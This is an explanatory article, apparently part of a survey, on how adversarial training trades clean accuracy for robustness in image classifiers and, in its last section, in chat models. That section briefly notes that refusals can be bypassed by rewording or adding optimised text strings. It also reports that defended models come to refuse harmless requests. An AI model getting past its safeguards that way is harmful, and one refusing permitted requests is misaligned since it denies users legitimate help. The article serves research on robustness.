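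Network size also matters. On handwritten digits, the strongest TRADES setting lowered a small network's clean accuracy from 99.2 to 97.5 per cent. A larger network trained with TRADES on the same data had a clean accuracy of 99.6 per cent, compared with 99.5 under ordinary training, and its robust accuracy rose from 86.0 to 98.7 per cent. Since the larger network avoided the loss in clean accuracy, the digits themselves can't have caused it.

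### The gap in 2026

Papers on robust training often don't report the accuracy of a comparable ordinary network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests robust image classifiers with AutoAttack. The table shows the most robust model for each task. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The numbers 8 and 4 are the largest changes allowed to a colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255. The second row instead limits the overall length of the change.

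| Task and attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, up to 8 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, length up to 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, up to 8 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, up to 4 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

These gaps overstate how much robust training itself lowers accuracy, because the best ordinary models also differ in design and training data. CoCa holds the ImageNet record, and its developers first trained it on billions of images from other sources. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same design, the average gap was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages include weak models from as early as 2018, so they may overstate how much the best current methods lower accuracy. The ordinary models' accuracies come from published results, and the training procedures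 behind them may differ.

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the table doesn't show whether anyone did better in 2025 or 2026. It also omits some strong results. In 2024 Zeyu Wang and colleagues trained a model with about a billion parameters on a huge collection of web images and reported about 84 per cent clean and 71 per cent robust accuracy on ImageNet.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose that an ordinary network fails whenever someone attacks it, and that a share *q* of all inputs are attacks. On CIFAR-10 the robust model in the first row loses 5.9 points on the other inputs and gains 75.3 points on the attacked ones. It has the higher overall accuracy if

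$$75.3\,q>5.9\,(1-q),$$

which means that *q* is above about 7 per cent. For the ImageNet model in the table, the threshold is about 16 per cent. Most systems probably face far fewer attacks than that, so the robust model makes sense only if errors under attack are much more harmful than ordinary ones. Here *q* has the same role as the weight that a restricted Bayes rule puts on the worst case.

Researchers often reduce the trade-off to one number, which can be misleading. *Robust Alignment* (2026) ranks methods on CIFAR-100 by the mean of clean and robust accuracy, and reports that its method beats nine earlier ones. One of the nine, SOVR, has a mean of 38.2, from 52.1 per cent clean and 24.3 per cent robust accuracy. An ordinary network of similar size reaches 72.9 per cent clean accuracy, by Bunzel's figures. Its mean would be about 36.5 even if its robust accuracy were zero, so SOVR could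 score less than two points higher despite being much more robust.

### Does scale close the gap?

Clean and robust accuracy have risen together as networks and data sets have grown. An older copy of the RobustBench table on the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website lists two models trained with an extra 50 million synthetic images. Both had a clean accuracy of about 93.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 and a robust accuracy of about 71 per cent. These figures are well above those of Mądry and colleagues' best network, even though that network faced a weaker attack. The comparison does not separate the effect of the extra data from those of larger networks and better training methods, but it shows that a robust network can exceed the earlier network's clean accuracy of 87 per cent.

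Brian Bartoldson and colleagues studied scale more systematically in 2024. They trained CIFAR-10 networks of many sizes on synthetic data of varying amount and quality, and fitted curves that predict robust accuracy from these factors. Earlier record holders had used their computing power inefficiently, and a better balance between network size and data gave 93.7 per cent clean and 73.7 per cent robust accuracy. But the curves predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90 per cent, so closing the remaining gap through scale alone would be impractical.

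In a small test, people also labelled only about 90 per cent of the altered photographs correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues attribute this to attacks that change a picture so much that it no longer clearly shows its original subject. This complicates Yang and colleagues' argument. Their classifier would still give such a picture its original label, because its colour values stay closest to those of its own class, but that label may not be right if people no longer see the original subject. Part of the gap in robust accuracy may therefore come from how the test defines a correct answer. This explanation doesn't apply to clean accuracy, because people label the unaltered photographs without much difficulty.

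These predictions extrapolate far beyond the networks that Bartoldson and colleagues trained, and a new training method could change the curves. They also cover only one type of attack on one dataset of small photographs.

### When altered inputs raise accuracy

Training on slightly altered images can improve clean accuracy when the alterations resemble variations that a good model should ignore. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Clean accuracy rose from 99.31 to 99.36 per cent with altered images alone, and to 99.43 per cent with an equal mix of altered and ordinary images. These gains are 5 and 12 of the 10,000 test images, so they could be due to chance. With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, training on altered images lowered clean accuracy to 97.37 per cent.

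On CIFAR-10, training against pixel changes of up to 2 on the 0-to-255 scale lowered clean accuracy from 92.2 to 89.6 per cent, and training against changes of up to 8 lowered it to 79.6 per cent. Adding unaltered photographs to the training with the larger changes raised clean accuracy to 84.7 per cent but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9 to 37.6 per cent.

Other researchers have obtained larger gains by training for clean accuracy instead of robustness. Cihang Xie and colleagues (2019) trained ImageNet networks on both ordinary and altered photographs. Many networks rescale their internal signals using averages over the training data, and Xie's group kept separate averages for the two kinds of photograph. This raised the clean accuracy of one large network by 0.7 points. Chen Zhu and colleagues (2020) altered the lists of numbers that represent words in a network. This raised the average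 score of BERT, a widely used language model, from 78.3 to 79.4 on a standard set of language tasks. Both methods use the worst case as a form of regularisation, and the gains do not show that the models resist strong attacks.

### The cost in language models

Chat models normally refuse requests for dangerous help, but people can often get past the refusals by rewording a request or adding a specially chosen string of text. In adversarial fine-tuning, developers search for such attacks and train the model to refuse despite them. They usually mix in ordinary conversations to keep the model useful, so the training objective is again a weighted sum of an average loss and a worst-case loss.

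A model that refused every request would score perfectly on the worst-case part, like the classifier in the striped example that always gives the same answer. Evaluators therefore have to check both the model's scores on ordinary tasks and how often it refuses harmless requests. A multiple-choice knowledge test can miss these refusals, because a model may still pick the right letter but refuse to tell a story when the request is worded like the harmful ones in its training data.

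In an early example from 2024, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, against strings of text that an algorithm kept optimising during training. The model became much better at resisting such attacks but lost some of its conversational ability. Later that year, Sophie Xhonneux and colleagues found that the model also refused many harmless requests. They proposed altering the model's numerical representations of words, which takes much less computation than searching for text. Across five small open models, this greatly improved resistance to several attacks and mostly preserved the models' usefulness.

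As with images, part of the loss in average performance depended on the training method. But these were small models from 2024, so their results are weak evidence about the loss in the much larger models companies now deploy. Language also lacks an equivalent of Yang and colleagues' distance between classes, because changing a few words can turn a harmless request into a harmful one. For some requests near the boundary, a model may therefore have to either refuse too often or help too often, whatever the training method.
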